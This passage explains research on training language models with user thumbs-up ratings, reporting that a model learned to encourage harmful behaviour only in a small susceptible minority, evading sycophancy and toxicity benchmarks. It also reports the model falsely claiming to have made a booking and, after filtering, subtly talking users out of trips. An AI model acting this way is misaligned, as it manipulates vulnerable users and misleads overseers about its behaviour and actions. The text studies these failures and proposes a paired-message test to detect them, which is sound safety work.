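### Training on user feedback

Satisfaction scores are even more dangerous when a company uses them to train the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority preferred replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour and rated those well instead.

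Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from cues in their background information. The researchers had described these users as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, but the result held even when the model wasn't given that description.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, because it behaved harmfully only towards those users, whom the benchmarks didn't include. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, so a team could have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the model.

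Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In a setting where the chatbot's booking tool was broken, the original training taught the model to falsely claim that it had made the booking. With the filter, the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the susceptible ones would rate replies, so the study shows that this kind of training can make a model more harmful but doesn't measure how often that happens in real products. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result wasn't limited to one model. The researchers argue that the risk is real if even a small share of actual users would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

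Later work has taken the concern seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. It describes the evidence on personalized persuasion as mixed, with some studies finding that personalization increases persuasion by about 3 percentage points and others finding little or no increase. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested people rather than simulated users, on questions about public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measured separately how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed.

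A company that trains on user feedback can look for this problem by sending the model pairs of messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user. Both users might be thinking about quitting a medicine, but the first mentions that her sister is a nurse and the second says that she listens only to the chatbot. The pairs should resemble the conversations in the training data, because the model may respond to cues that a tester wouldn't think of. If the second user gets worse advice after a round of training than before it, the company should stop the release, even if the average score has improved.
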